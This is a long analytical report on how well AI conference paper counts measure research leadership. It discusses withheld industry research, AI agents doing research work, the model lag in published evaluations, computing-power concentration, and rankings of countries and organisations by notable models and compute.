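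Anthropic's figure is almost certainly too low. ETO's *Anthropic* page lists only nine AI articles in total and 11 AI workers, so its data are probably old or incomplete. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers only generative AI, but credits Anthropic with 62 papers and OpenAI with 64, after adjusting for the number of authors. It credits Google DeepMind with 969. OpenAI therefore looks 18 times as productive as Anthropic in ETO's data, but about equally productive in the 2025 paper's. The most likely reason is that the 2025 paper's data include more preprints and other work outside conferences, where Anthropic publishes much of its research.

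ETO reports that OpenAI's output of AI articles fell by 11% between 2020 and 2023, while the company launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI had also closed its robotics team, so secrecy may not be the only reason for the decline. Its robotics papers fell by 50%, while its papers on language processing grew by 35% and those on AI safety by 75%. These percentages are based on small numbers, with only 18 robotics papers from 2015 to 2025, but they show that a company's count can fall simply because it changes what it works on.

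Moving to bigger teams can also lower a lab's conference count. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers in teams of five, and each team publishes one conference paper a year, for a total of 20. The lab then hires 200 more people and puts them all on one large model, which it describes in a single technical report on its website. The original teams keep working, but the lab blocks half of their papers to protect the model. Its conference count falls from 20 to 10, although it has three times as many researchers and a much better model.

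*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared companies by papers, citations, size of training runs and contributions to new algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic were newcomers with short publication records, but their training runs were at least as large as those of much bigger companies. Tencent had less influence than the leading American companies on many of these measures, although ETO ranks it fourth in the world for AI articles.

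Analysts can also study the people credited on a model. The Economist looked at 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. It also found that none of DeepSeek R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China. These lists include researchers a conference count would miss. But the GPT-5 list also includes designers, managers and marketing staff, and each company decides whom to credit.

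### Why companies hold work back

The most obvious motive for withholding research is money. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with 10% less computing power, its competitors can use the idea as soon as they read about it. Patents offer little protection, partly because it is hard to prove how another company trained its model. Secrecy costs nothing and can work for as long as the company's staff stay or keep the secret.

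Security can be a better reason than competition to withhold research. Publishing a way to break widely used cryptography would help criminals before the owners of affected systems could replace it, and security researchers have long delayed publication in such cases. But a company can also cite safety when its main concern is competition. OpenAI gave both reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, and outsiders usually can't tell which mattered more.

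Lawsuits also give companies a reason to say little about their training data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A detailed list of sources in a conference paper would make such claims easier to bring.

Some important work also makes a poor conference paper. To prepare training data, a company collects billions of web pages, removes duplicates, filters out bad writing and decides how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to include. It tests these choices by training small models on different mixtures. This work can greatly improve a model, but it may consist of hundreds of small decisions that hold only for that data, with no idea that a reviewer would call new.

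The engineering of large training runs is also poorly suited to conferences. Meta's technical report on Llama 3 describes a 54-day period of training on 16,384 chips with 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day. Most came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta's engineers built tools to find faults and restart quickly, and kept the system doing useful training more than 90% of the time. Llama 3 could not have been trained without this work, but most of it would not fit in the nine pages of a NeurIPS paper or interest many reviewers.

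Conferences do accept some work of this kind. Hugging Face presented FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, at NeurIPS 2024. The paper fully explains how the team chose the filters. It was in the datasets and benchmarks track, so a count of main-track papers would exclude it.

Finally, companies gain less from peer review than academics, whose careers depend on acceptances. A model that solves problems rivals' models cannot is a better advertisement for a company than a conference poster, and it does not require a seven-month wait.

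### Results announced elsewhere in 2026

Several of the year's biggest AI results were made public outside conferences. In *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, Hammersley (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra, that he had found with Claude Fable 5. He announced it in a tweet during the football World Cup final, and the tweet had more than 39 million views within about a week. Hammersley found it notable that Alpöge had not posted even a preprint, and that his job gave him access to the most advanced models.

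On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and a computer-checkable version was ready the next day. OpenAI published both a week later.

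These results could be verified without conference reviewers. Anyone can check the Jacobian counterexample quickly, and a computer program checked both of OpenAI's proofs line by line, which is more reliable than review by three or four volunteers over a few weeks.

Conferences also establish who did what first, which a proof checker can't do. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A dated conference submission would have shown OpenAI's version to independent experts before the announcement, though it might not have settled the dispute, since Buckmaster's work was unpublished.

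These proofs are mathematics, so NeurIPS would not have been the natural place for any of them. Even if OpenAI had sent them all to the best journals, its count of AI conference papers would have stayed the same. The AI research lies in the models and in the system that organised 10,000 agents, and a company can publish a full proof without revealing how it trained the model that found it. A conference count can therefore miss both the most impressive public evidence of what a lab can do and the private research behind it.

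### When AI agents do the research

Conference counts use lists of human authors and their employers. That worked well enough when people did nearly all the research, but it works less well as AI agents take over some of it.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work. If Anthropic's staff did as much as before and Claude's share was entirely extra, total work would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times what the people did alone. If Claude instead took over tasks people would have done, and they spent the time saved checking its work, the total might hardly have changed. A count of Anthropic's researchers would be the same in both cases.

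In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, a lab with 100 researchers would use $60 million of AI a year. Counting the people who could appear on its papers would not show how greatly it differs from a lab with 100 researchers and no AI.

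The problem is worse for measures that count people than for those that count papers. Two labs might each publish ten equally good papers, the first with 60 different authors and the second with 20 because agents ran most of its experiments. The labs would tie on papers, but MacroPolo's method would credit the first with three times as much talent. If American labs adopt agents sooner than Chinese universities do, America's share of authors could fall for this reason alone.

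Listing the agents as authors would not help much. Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organised in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author. Counting its papers by first author would mean assigning each one to a model, and it is hard to decide which country deserves the credit if a student in Brazil uses an American model to test an idea from a Chinese paper. The number of agents is not a sensible measure of effort either, because a company can start 10,000 copies of a model and stop them four days later.

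Agents can also raise conference counts, because academics use them to run experiments and write papers, and then submit the results. Agents may therefore increase what universities publish, while most of what they add inside the frontier labs stays there. Both effects would widen the gap between what a count shows and what the labs know.

### What companies still publish

Companies still take part in the conferences. Google had more than 400 papers at NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026 combined. According to Data Party THU, Microsoft researchers were on 15 of the talks at ICLR 2026 and Meta researchers on 14, more than any American university. Poleg's *Companies Publishing the Most AI Research*, which uses OpenAlex data, finds that Alphabet and Microsoft still publish the most AI articles of any companies and that several Chinese companies are catching up quickly.

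Companies also go to conferences to hire people and hear about new research. Google sponsored NeurIPS 2025 at one of the highest levels and had its own booth. The conference's fact sheet lists an industry section with 20 demonstrations, 19 talks or panels and 11 workshops (NeurIPS, 2025), none of which count as papers. PulseAugur's *Frontier AI Labs Prioritize Conference Attendance for Recruiting and Research* summarises a post by a Reddit user who saw many people from OpenAI and Anthropic at ICML and NeurIPS but few presenting. This is one person's impression, but it fits the low paper counts.

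Some companies still present work on their main models. A team from Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, led one of the best papers at NeurIPS 2025, as Praas and colleagues noted. The team tested more than 30 versions of a small change to the attention mechanism and found that a simple gate, which lets the model turn down parts of its own signal, made training more stable and improved the models. The experiments needed far more computing power than most universities have. The award committee praised the team for sharing its results when others in the field were sharing less.

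Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tend to explain more than other companies. DeepSeek has described the design, training method and hardware of its V3 and R1 models in detail, and other laboratories have reproduced parts of the work. A company that gives away its model has less to protect, because outsiders can inspect the design anyway, and a good description encourages people to build on it. But even DeepSeek was vague about where its training data came from. A technical report is also not a conference paper, even when the model's weights are open, so the companies that explain most about their models can still rank low in a count of conference papers.

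China led the United States by 342 papers in the first-author count for NeurIPS 2025. For withheld work to explain the whole gap, American companies would have had to keep back that many papers of NeurIPS quality, almost twice as many as Google had accepted that year. With six authors each, those papers would have about 2,050 author places, which the large American labs could probably fill from their own staff. But Chinese companies also withhold papers, and each one adds one to the number American companies would have had to withhold.

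Paper counts also measure this kind of work poorly. A training method that saves 10% of a billion-dollar computing budget is worth $100 million to the company that keeps it secret, but publishing it at NeurIPS would add only one paper to the count for the company's country.

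## How far behind the frontier is published research on AI models?

Even when researchers publish everything they learn, their papers may be about models that are no longer the best. They may choose an older model because it is cheap or familiar, and newer ones may come out while the paper is under review. Conference counts don't measure this lag, so in 2026 a paper that tests GPT-3.5 adds as much to a country's count as one that tests the most capable model available.

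### The "Frontier Lag" study

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far behind the frontier the models tested in published papers were. They posted the study in May 2026 and revised it in September. For the revision, they searched OpenAlex for papers on language models published between January 2022 and the start of April 2026, and found 112,303. They used an AI model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. Many were about medicine, and the rest covered law, coding, education, scientific reasoning or other fields.

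Gringras and Salahshoor compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model tested from the score of the best model available to the public at the time. If a team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0 points) when the best available model was Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), the gap would be 7.9 points.

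The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which one could be calculated. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the typical paper tested a model roughly ten months behind the frontier. About 17% of the papers tested the best model available.

The size of the gap depends heavily on two assumptions. Only 18% of the papers with readable full text reported when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the other tests took place 180 days before publication. They also treated "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 in the many papers that gave only that name, although the product has run on several models. The table shows how the median changes under other assumptions. The last column converts points into months at 12.5 points a year.

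| Assumption | Median gap, points | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 10.45 | 10 |
| Tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 | 14 |
| Tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 | 4 |
| "ChatGPT" means OpenAI's best model in ChatGPT at the time | 2.21 | 2 |
| Papers that mention "ChatGPT" anywhere without a version left out | 7.49 | 7 |
| Only papers that state the test date | 3.52 | 3 |

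The typical paper is two to 14 months behind the frontier, depending on the assumptions used. Treating "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 probably makes some gaps too large. In 189 of the papers treated this way, the full text named the actual model, which was closer to the frontier than GPT-3.5 in 119 cases and never further away. But correcting those papers left the overall median at 10.45.

The low figure for papers with a stated date may partly reflect when they appeared. Papers with readable full text came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and the median gap for all papers published in 2024 was only 2.21 points, compared with 14.01 for papers from 2025 onwards. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the gap widened by about four points a year on average, as researchers moved to better models only about two-thirds as fast as the frontier advanced.

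They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts contained a conclusion about AI or language models in general, such as "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", rather than about the model tested. In a smaller set labelled by people, the share rose from 42% for papers from 2022–2024 to 60% for those from 2025–2026.

A general conclusion is less of a problem if the tested model was the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore counted papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind the frontier (about one major generation), used weak test settings or reported them poorly, and drew a general conclusion about AI without a comparison to human performance. In the four fields where they expected such a comparison, 790 of 8,921 papers (8.9%) did all three. They did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so some of these conclusions may still be right.

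### What this says about AI conferences

*Frontier Lag* provides very little direct evidence about the conferences that analysts count. Its breakdown by publication type includes 5,231 journal papers but only 63 papers from conference proceedings, and it does not name the conferences. Many typical NeurIPS papers would not have qualified, because the study excluded papers that proposed a technique without testing it on a practical task and papers that tested only the team's own unreleased model.

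The median gap was 12.63 points for journal papers and 10.45 for the 63 conference papers, but only 2.91 for arXiv preprints. Since many machine learning papers appear on arXiv before a conference accepts them, the preprint figure is probably a better guide to NeurIPS than the overall median. It is still rough, because the preprints include work from medicine and other fields.

In language processing, *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* lists the models used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive that covers the ACL, EMNLP and NAACL conferences as well as workshops and some journals. Of the papers published since 2023, 48% used a closed model (one that outsiders can use but not download) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. About 54% used an open-weight model, and many used both kinds.

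The open-weight models were mostly small, with a median size of eight billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). A model of that size can run on a single good graphics card. Among closed models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the most common by a wide margin. GPT-4 was the best model available for much of 2023, so papers that used it may have been current when their authors did the work. Some authors used a model only as a tool, for example to label data, and an older one may have been good enough for that.

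These papers also become harder to check as companies retire their models. By June 2026, about a third of the papers that used closed models from the three companies had used at least one that was no longer available. For 1,348 papers, all the closed models they used from these companies had been shut down, so nobody could rerun those experiments through the companies' official services. Authors gave the exact version in only 14% of mentions of closed models, which makes it hard to know what they tested.

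### From experiment to presentation

Publishing at a conference adds further delay. The next table uses NeurIPS's dates for 2026 and two model releases that Gringras and Salahshoor mention. The last column estimates how far the best available score would rise after submission if it kept rising by 12.5 points a year.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after submission | Expected rise in best score |
|---|---|---|---|
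| 24 April | OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 to developers; DeepSeek releases V4 Pro | −12 | |
| 6 May | Full papers due | 0 | 0 |
| 22 July | Authors receive reviews | 77 | 2.6 |
| 24 September | NeurIPS announces decisions | 141 | 4.8 |
| 6 November | Final versions due | 184 | 6.3 |
| 8 December | Main conference opens in Sydney | 216 | 7.4 |

Authors had 12 days to use GPT-5.5 before the deadline, enough to add it to a finished set of tests but hardly enough to plan and carry out a new study. In July, while they were waiting for reviews, a mathematician at Anthropic announced the Jacobian counterexample, which he had found with the newer Claude Fable 5. Even a team that tested the best available model on 6 May would probably be about seven points behind the frontier when it presented its poster in December. That gap is nearly as large as the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

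Other researchers can often read a preprint long before the proceedings appear. The delay matters more to an analyst who waits for the proceedings, because their count for December 2026 mostly describes work that teams had finished by early May.

Much of the delay comes before submission. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) studied 1,845 publications that evaluated language models, many of them medical. For the 545 journal articles with usable dates, the newest model tested was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of another 137 days. Of the articles that appeared after a newer version of their model had come out, 81% were already outdated when they reached the journal, so faster reviewing would have kept only a minority from being outdated at publication.

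The 299 days include more than research time. A team may have started with an old model, or another journal may have rejected the paper first. The newest model in preprints was younger, with a median age of 218 days. If a team submitted a paper to NeurIPS in May and its newest model was 218 days old, that model would be 434 days old when the conference opened in December. The wait between submission and opening would account for about half of that age. This is only an illustration, since few of the preprints were probably written for NeurIPS.

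Gabashvili's sample also contains 77 items from conference proceedings, with a median model age of 509 days at publication. That is close to the journal figure, but the conference sample is small and some of the dates are approximate. The journals took 137 days from receipt to publication, about as long as NeurIPS took just to reach a decision in 2026, so conferences are not always faster.

Medical researchers switch to newer models, but too slowly to keep up with new releases. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model family a study named and the study's publication. By the second quarter of 2026, the average was 6.08 quarters, or about a year and a half. The paper estimates that it would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept using the same mix of model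 families as in 2023.

### The divide in computing power

Cost is one possible reason for using older or smaller models. Researchers who use a company's model usually pay for each test, and those who train or run their own need expensive chips. Gringras and Salahshoor did not try to establish how much of the lag is due to cost. Other researchers have studied whether access to computing power affects who publishes at conferences and how influential their papers are.

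In the best-known early study, *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, some on AI and others on subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing. They wanted to know who gained and who lost after 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and researchers rushed to train neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs).

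Ahmed and Wahed used conferences outside AI to estimate what would have happened at the AI conferences without the rise of deep learning. They combined the trends at those other conferences so that the result matched the AI conferences before 2012, then compared the two after 2012. This technique, called a synthetic control, helps separate the effect of deep learning from any general increase in company publishing across computer science, which a simple before-and-after comparison could not do.

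| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

The company figure is for technology firms in the Fortune Global 500, which averaged only 23 papers a year per computer science conference. They published more papers on their own and worked with outside researchers mainly at elite universities. Lower-ranked universities published less than Ahmed and Wahed would have expected from the trend outside AI, though not necessarily less than before 2012.

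The evidence that computing power caused this split is indirect. Ahmed and Wahed compared the words in the papers and found that large technology companies wrote more than universities did about deep learning, which needs a lot of computing power. But those companies also had private data and could afford to hire professors. Ahmed and Wahed cite another study, which found that large firms recruited 180 academics from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. The companies had all of these advantages at once, and any of them could have led to more papers.

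The difference is clearest in the training of large models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, that Epoch AI identified none from academia, and that the computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. In the United States, a public programme called the National AI Research Resource pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the government awarded $35 million for a centre to run its successor. Divided among 900 recipients, that would be about $39,000 each, which would cover little of the cost of training a large model.

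### Does more computing power make a paper more influential?

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 main-conference papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL between 2020 and 2025. They recorded the type and number of GPUs each paper reported, then multiplied the number by that type's theoretical top speed. For example, eight GPUs that can each do 300 trillion operations a second would count as 2,400 trillion.

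The median computing speed rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, mostly because researchers bought newer chips and used a few more of them. Very large systems remained rare. Among the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count, 36% reported one or two and only 12% reported nine or more.

Computing power was far more concentrated than citations or awards. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the reported capacity. The same papers received 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. If hardware had nothing to do with citations, they would have received about 20% of them, so more powerful hardware seems to help somewhat. Of the papers with the most powerful hardware, 14.5% were among the most-cited tenth of their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the others.

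After adjusting for differences such as topic and year, Chen, Bao and colleagues found that ten times as much computing capacity was associated with only a small rise in citations, about 3.5 percentile points. That is the difference between a paper that is more cited than 50% of similar papers and one that is more cited than 53.5% of them.

The result applies only to the kinds of research that reach these conferences. Only 39% of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, and the measure ignores how long the GPUs ran. The sample also leaves out experiments that teams could not afford to run, and it includes few systems close in size to the 16,384-chip one that trained Llama 3. More GPUs may add little to the influence of a typical language-processing paper and still be essential for training a frontier model.

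*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about large general-purpose models. Institutions with more total computing speed tended to publish more papers and receive more citations, but some with modest resources also produced highly cited work. In that study, total speed was a better guide to citations than the number of GPUs, whereas Chen, Bao and colleagues found that the number of GPUs was more consistently linked to citations than how new they were. Both results could be right, because one study compares institutions and the other compares papers.

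### Frontier research without a frontier model

Plenty of advanced AI research doesn't need the latest model. A theorist can prove why a training method works without running a large experiment. Researchers who study what happens inside a model need access to its parameters, which rules out most closed models. They may also learn more from a small model because it is easier to analyze. A good new test can stay useful after the first models it was tried on are out of date, since other people can use it on later ones. NeurIPS invites papers on theory and in-depth analysis of existing methods.

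Researchers can also test an idea with little computing power before others use it on a much larger scale. Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two graphics cards of a kind sold for video games. Ahmed and Wahed report that large companies invested more in specialised hardware, including Google's own AI chips, in the years after AlexNet's win. A 2012 list of the groups with the most computing power would have left out the Toronto team, even though its work gave others a reason to buy more.

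AlexNet was unusual, though, and competed directly with the best systems of its day. A small team today can still test a new training method on a small model, but it often can't find out whether the method works on a frontier model. The team then has to publish the method and hope that a company tries it. If the company doesn't report the result, even the inventors may not learn how important their paper was.

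Leaving out papers that use old or small models would remove some of the field's best ideas along with the outdated tests, and it might not change the comparison between the United States and China much. In the ACL Anthology data, about 56% of American papers and 55% of Chinese papers used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, although Chinese researchers used open-weight models more often than Americans did (68% against 56%).

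## Do other measures give the same ranking?

There is more reason to trust counts of conference papers if other measures rank countries and organisations in the same order. Paper counts and other measures all put the United States and China far ahead of everyone else, but they differ on which is first. China leads in several recent counts of papers, while the United States leads in AI models and computing power.

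People often use paper counts to answer the wider question of which countries lead in AI research. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, printed The Economist's NeurIPS ranking under the title "Top AI Researchers by Country", although the ranking is based on where each paper's first author works.

### Four places compared

The table starts with The Economist's first-author count, the newest paper count that covers all four places. The model counts come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, meaning those it considers significant. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated the gap between the best models.

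The chip shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The supercomputer shares are calculated from the data for the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), except for the British capacity, which comes from the Federal Reserve's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (2025).

| Measure | US | China | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 papers, by first author | 31% | 37% | 10% | 4% |
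| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Best public model, December 2026 | Leads | About 3 months behind | No figure | No figure |
| Computing power of AI chips since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | No figure | No figure |
| Computing power of known AI supercomputers, July 2025 | 69% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |

The EU came second for frontier research in AI Watch's 2021 index, but it is a distant third here. It has 10% of the papers but about 1% of the notable models. Lower private investment is one likely reason. According to Haag (2025) of the Federal Reserve, private investors put more than $470 billion into American AI between 2013 and 2024, compared with roughly $50 billion across the EU.

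### Counting notable models

Epoch AI chooses notable models by hand. A model can qualify because it advanced the state of the art, has historical importance or is highly cited, so the list is not completely independent of the publication record. Stanford HAI credits each model in full to every country where an author's institution is located.

The totals also change as Epoch AI adds older models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) gave the United States 40 notable models for 2024 and China 15. The 2026 edition gives 50 and 30 for 2025 and says that both countries released more models in 2024, so its revised 2024 figures must be higher than those. China's count for 2024 therefore at least doubled after publication. The *Research and Development* web page gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025, though the ratio between the countries is almost the same as in the 2026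 edition.

A country's number of papers is only loosely related to its number of notable models. South Korea, Britain and Germany had similar numbers of first-author papers at NeurIPS 2025, but South Korea had five notable models that year, Britain one and Germany none. LG alone accounted for four of South Korea's five, so a single firm's decision to build large models can move a country several places in a ranking by notable models.

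Britain's figure also depends on how Google's models are classified. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Epoch AI lists the developer of Gemini 3.5 Flash as American. If all 12 of Google's notable models from 2025 also counted as British, Britain could have up to 13 and would rank third in the world.

### Comparing the best models

A count of models gives a small improvement the same weight as a major advance. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by measuring how good each model is. A model's lag is the time since a rival first reached the same score.

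Raschka used a similar index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. That is less than half the seven months between submitting a NeurIPS paper and presenting it. On its own index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, or about 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

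How far open-weight models lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but only four to six months on public ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

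These comparisons are between open and closed models, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Some Chinese companies also have closed models, and one of those could be closer to the frontier. The indices also leave out unreleased models. A high score does not show who discovered the methods behind a model, because a company can catch up by using other people's published ideas.

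### Computing power

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a useful measure because companies rarely spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run unless they are seriously trying to build a strong model. Researchers can also estimate it without a conference paper if a company discloses a few basic facts.

DeepSeek-V3 is an example. The model uses 37 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

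6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time. Dividing the operations by that figure gives about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip, around a third of the chip's top speed. That is a normal rate for a large training run, so the two disclosures are consistent.

The largest American companies now disclose much less. Stanford HAI notes that when neither the hardware nor the model's design is known, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from test scores. Compute estimated this way is not an independent check on capability.

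A country's position also depends on whether an analyst counts large models or adds up their compute. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) reports that 154 of the 331 models (47%) above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about the size of GPT-3, were American as of 2024. This count gives a model just over the threshold the same weight as one a thousand times larger. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the compute instead and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

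Another approach is to measure the hardware in each country. The figures for AI supercomputers cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, although *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) argues that the national shares are still broadly representative. The shares are not very precise, since Haag gives the United States 74% of capacity, but the data published with that article work out to 64%.

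China's share is especially uncertain. The Federal Reserve treats its Chinese figures as minimums because little information is public. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. But Haag cites local reports from March 2025 that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was idle.

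Most AI hardware is not used for frontier research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. A country whose companies serve many customers could therefore have a large share of the chips without doing much research. Measuring what each lab uses would be better, but Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) so far covers only American developers.

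### Universities and companies

The order changes even more for individual organisations. The next table compares the number of papers at ICLR 2026 with the number of notable models from 2025. The paper counts come from several sources, so small differences between the counts mean little.

| Organisation | ICLR 2026 papers | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 332 | 4 |
| Stanford University | About 165 | 0 or 1 |
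| Alibaba | 137 | 11 |
| ByteDance | 124 | 3 |
| Tencent | 96 | 0 or 1 |
| Google | Over 95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek | Probably under 30 | 4 |

Tsinghua had more than three times as many papers as Google but a third as many notable models. OpenAI had the most notable models, with 19, and Anthropic had seven, although neither publishes much at conferences. OpenAI's total partly reflects how often it releases models, since each release can count separately.

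Universities do much better in measures based on papers than in those based on notable models. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), they produced more of the 100 most-cited AI papers than any other type of institution in each of the previous three years. But companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, and universities alone produced one. At least three of Tsinghua's four notable models must therefore have been joint projects.

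The ranking also depends on the period. From 2014 to 2025, Stanford and Tsinghua each had 26 notable models, twice as many as Anthropic. A total for the whole period mostly shows who was important when universities could still afford to train leading models.

Another measure is whose ideas other developers adopt. Cottier and colleagues used this measure in their 2023 study of companies, with a dataset of the main algorithmic innovations behind large language models.

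Google, OpenAI and Meta had developed a large share of those innovations and carried out some of the largest training runs. The study covers the field as it was before the recent rise of Chinese models. In 2025 Alibaba had nearly four times as many notable models as Meta.

Adoption is closer to what people mean by important research than a paper count is. But others can only adopt an idea they know about, and outsiders can only trace its adoption if developers explain how their models work. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 without their training code. Measuring adoption therefore misses secret methods, as conference counts do.

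### Could publication records have revealed DeepSeek?

Staff numbers can show that a lab is growing even if it publishes nothing. Epoch AI (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had grown to thousands of employees but still had far fewer than Google DeepMind. These totals include people in sales and other jobs outside research, so analysts also study the careers of the people who build the models.

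DeepSeek is a good test because its success in January 2025 surprised many people. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, collected the publication records of 211 of the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. They compared this group with 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1, an earlier reasoning model.

| Group | Average citations | Median citations | Median h-index |
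|---|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek authors | 1,059 | 249 | 7 |
| The 31 authors on all five papers | 1,554 | 501 | 10 |
| OpenAI o1 authors | 4,403 | 338 | 6 |

Zegart and Johnston concluded that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than press reports had suggested, and the records support that. The records are weaker evidence that the team was academically stronger than OpenAI's, because the median DeepSeek author had fewer citations than the median o1 author. DeepSeek leads on citations only if its core group is compared with everyone on the o1 list. A fairer comparison would use OpenAI's core group too.

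Some of the records linked to DeepSeek's authors probably belong to other people. The American institutions in the records include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a fuel-cell company. OpenAlex, the database behind the study, may have combined researchers who share a name, which would credit some authors with other people's citations.

Zegart and Johnston also collected the data in February 2025, after DeepSeek had become famous. A Hoover Institution update in June 2026 added two newer papers and found that the median citation count had risen from 249 to 681. It attributed part of the increase to how quickly other researchers had adopted DeepSeek's work. A successful model can therefore improve its team's publication record, so a strong record measured afterwards does not show that anyone could have predicted the success.

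A proper test would use only papers published before the model came out, and compare DeepSeek with similar companies that did not succeed. Conference records did include at least one future founder, Moonshot AI's Yang Zhilin, who was in MacroPolo's 2019 sample. But the sample also included 674 other people, and nothing in it indicated who would build a leading model.

### What the law makes companies disclose

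New laws may provide information that companies would not otherwise publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's law will require frameworks and incident reports starting in January 2027.

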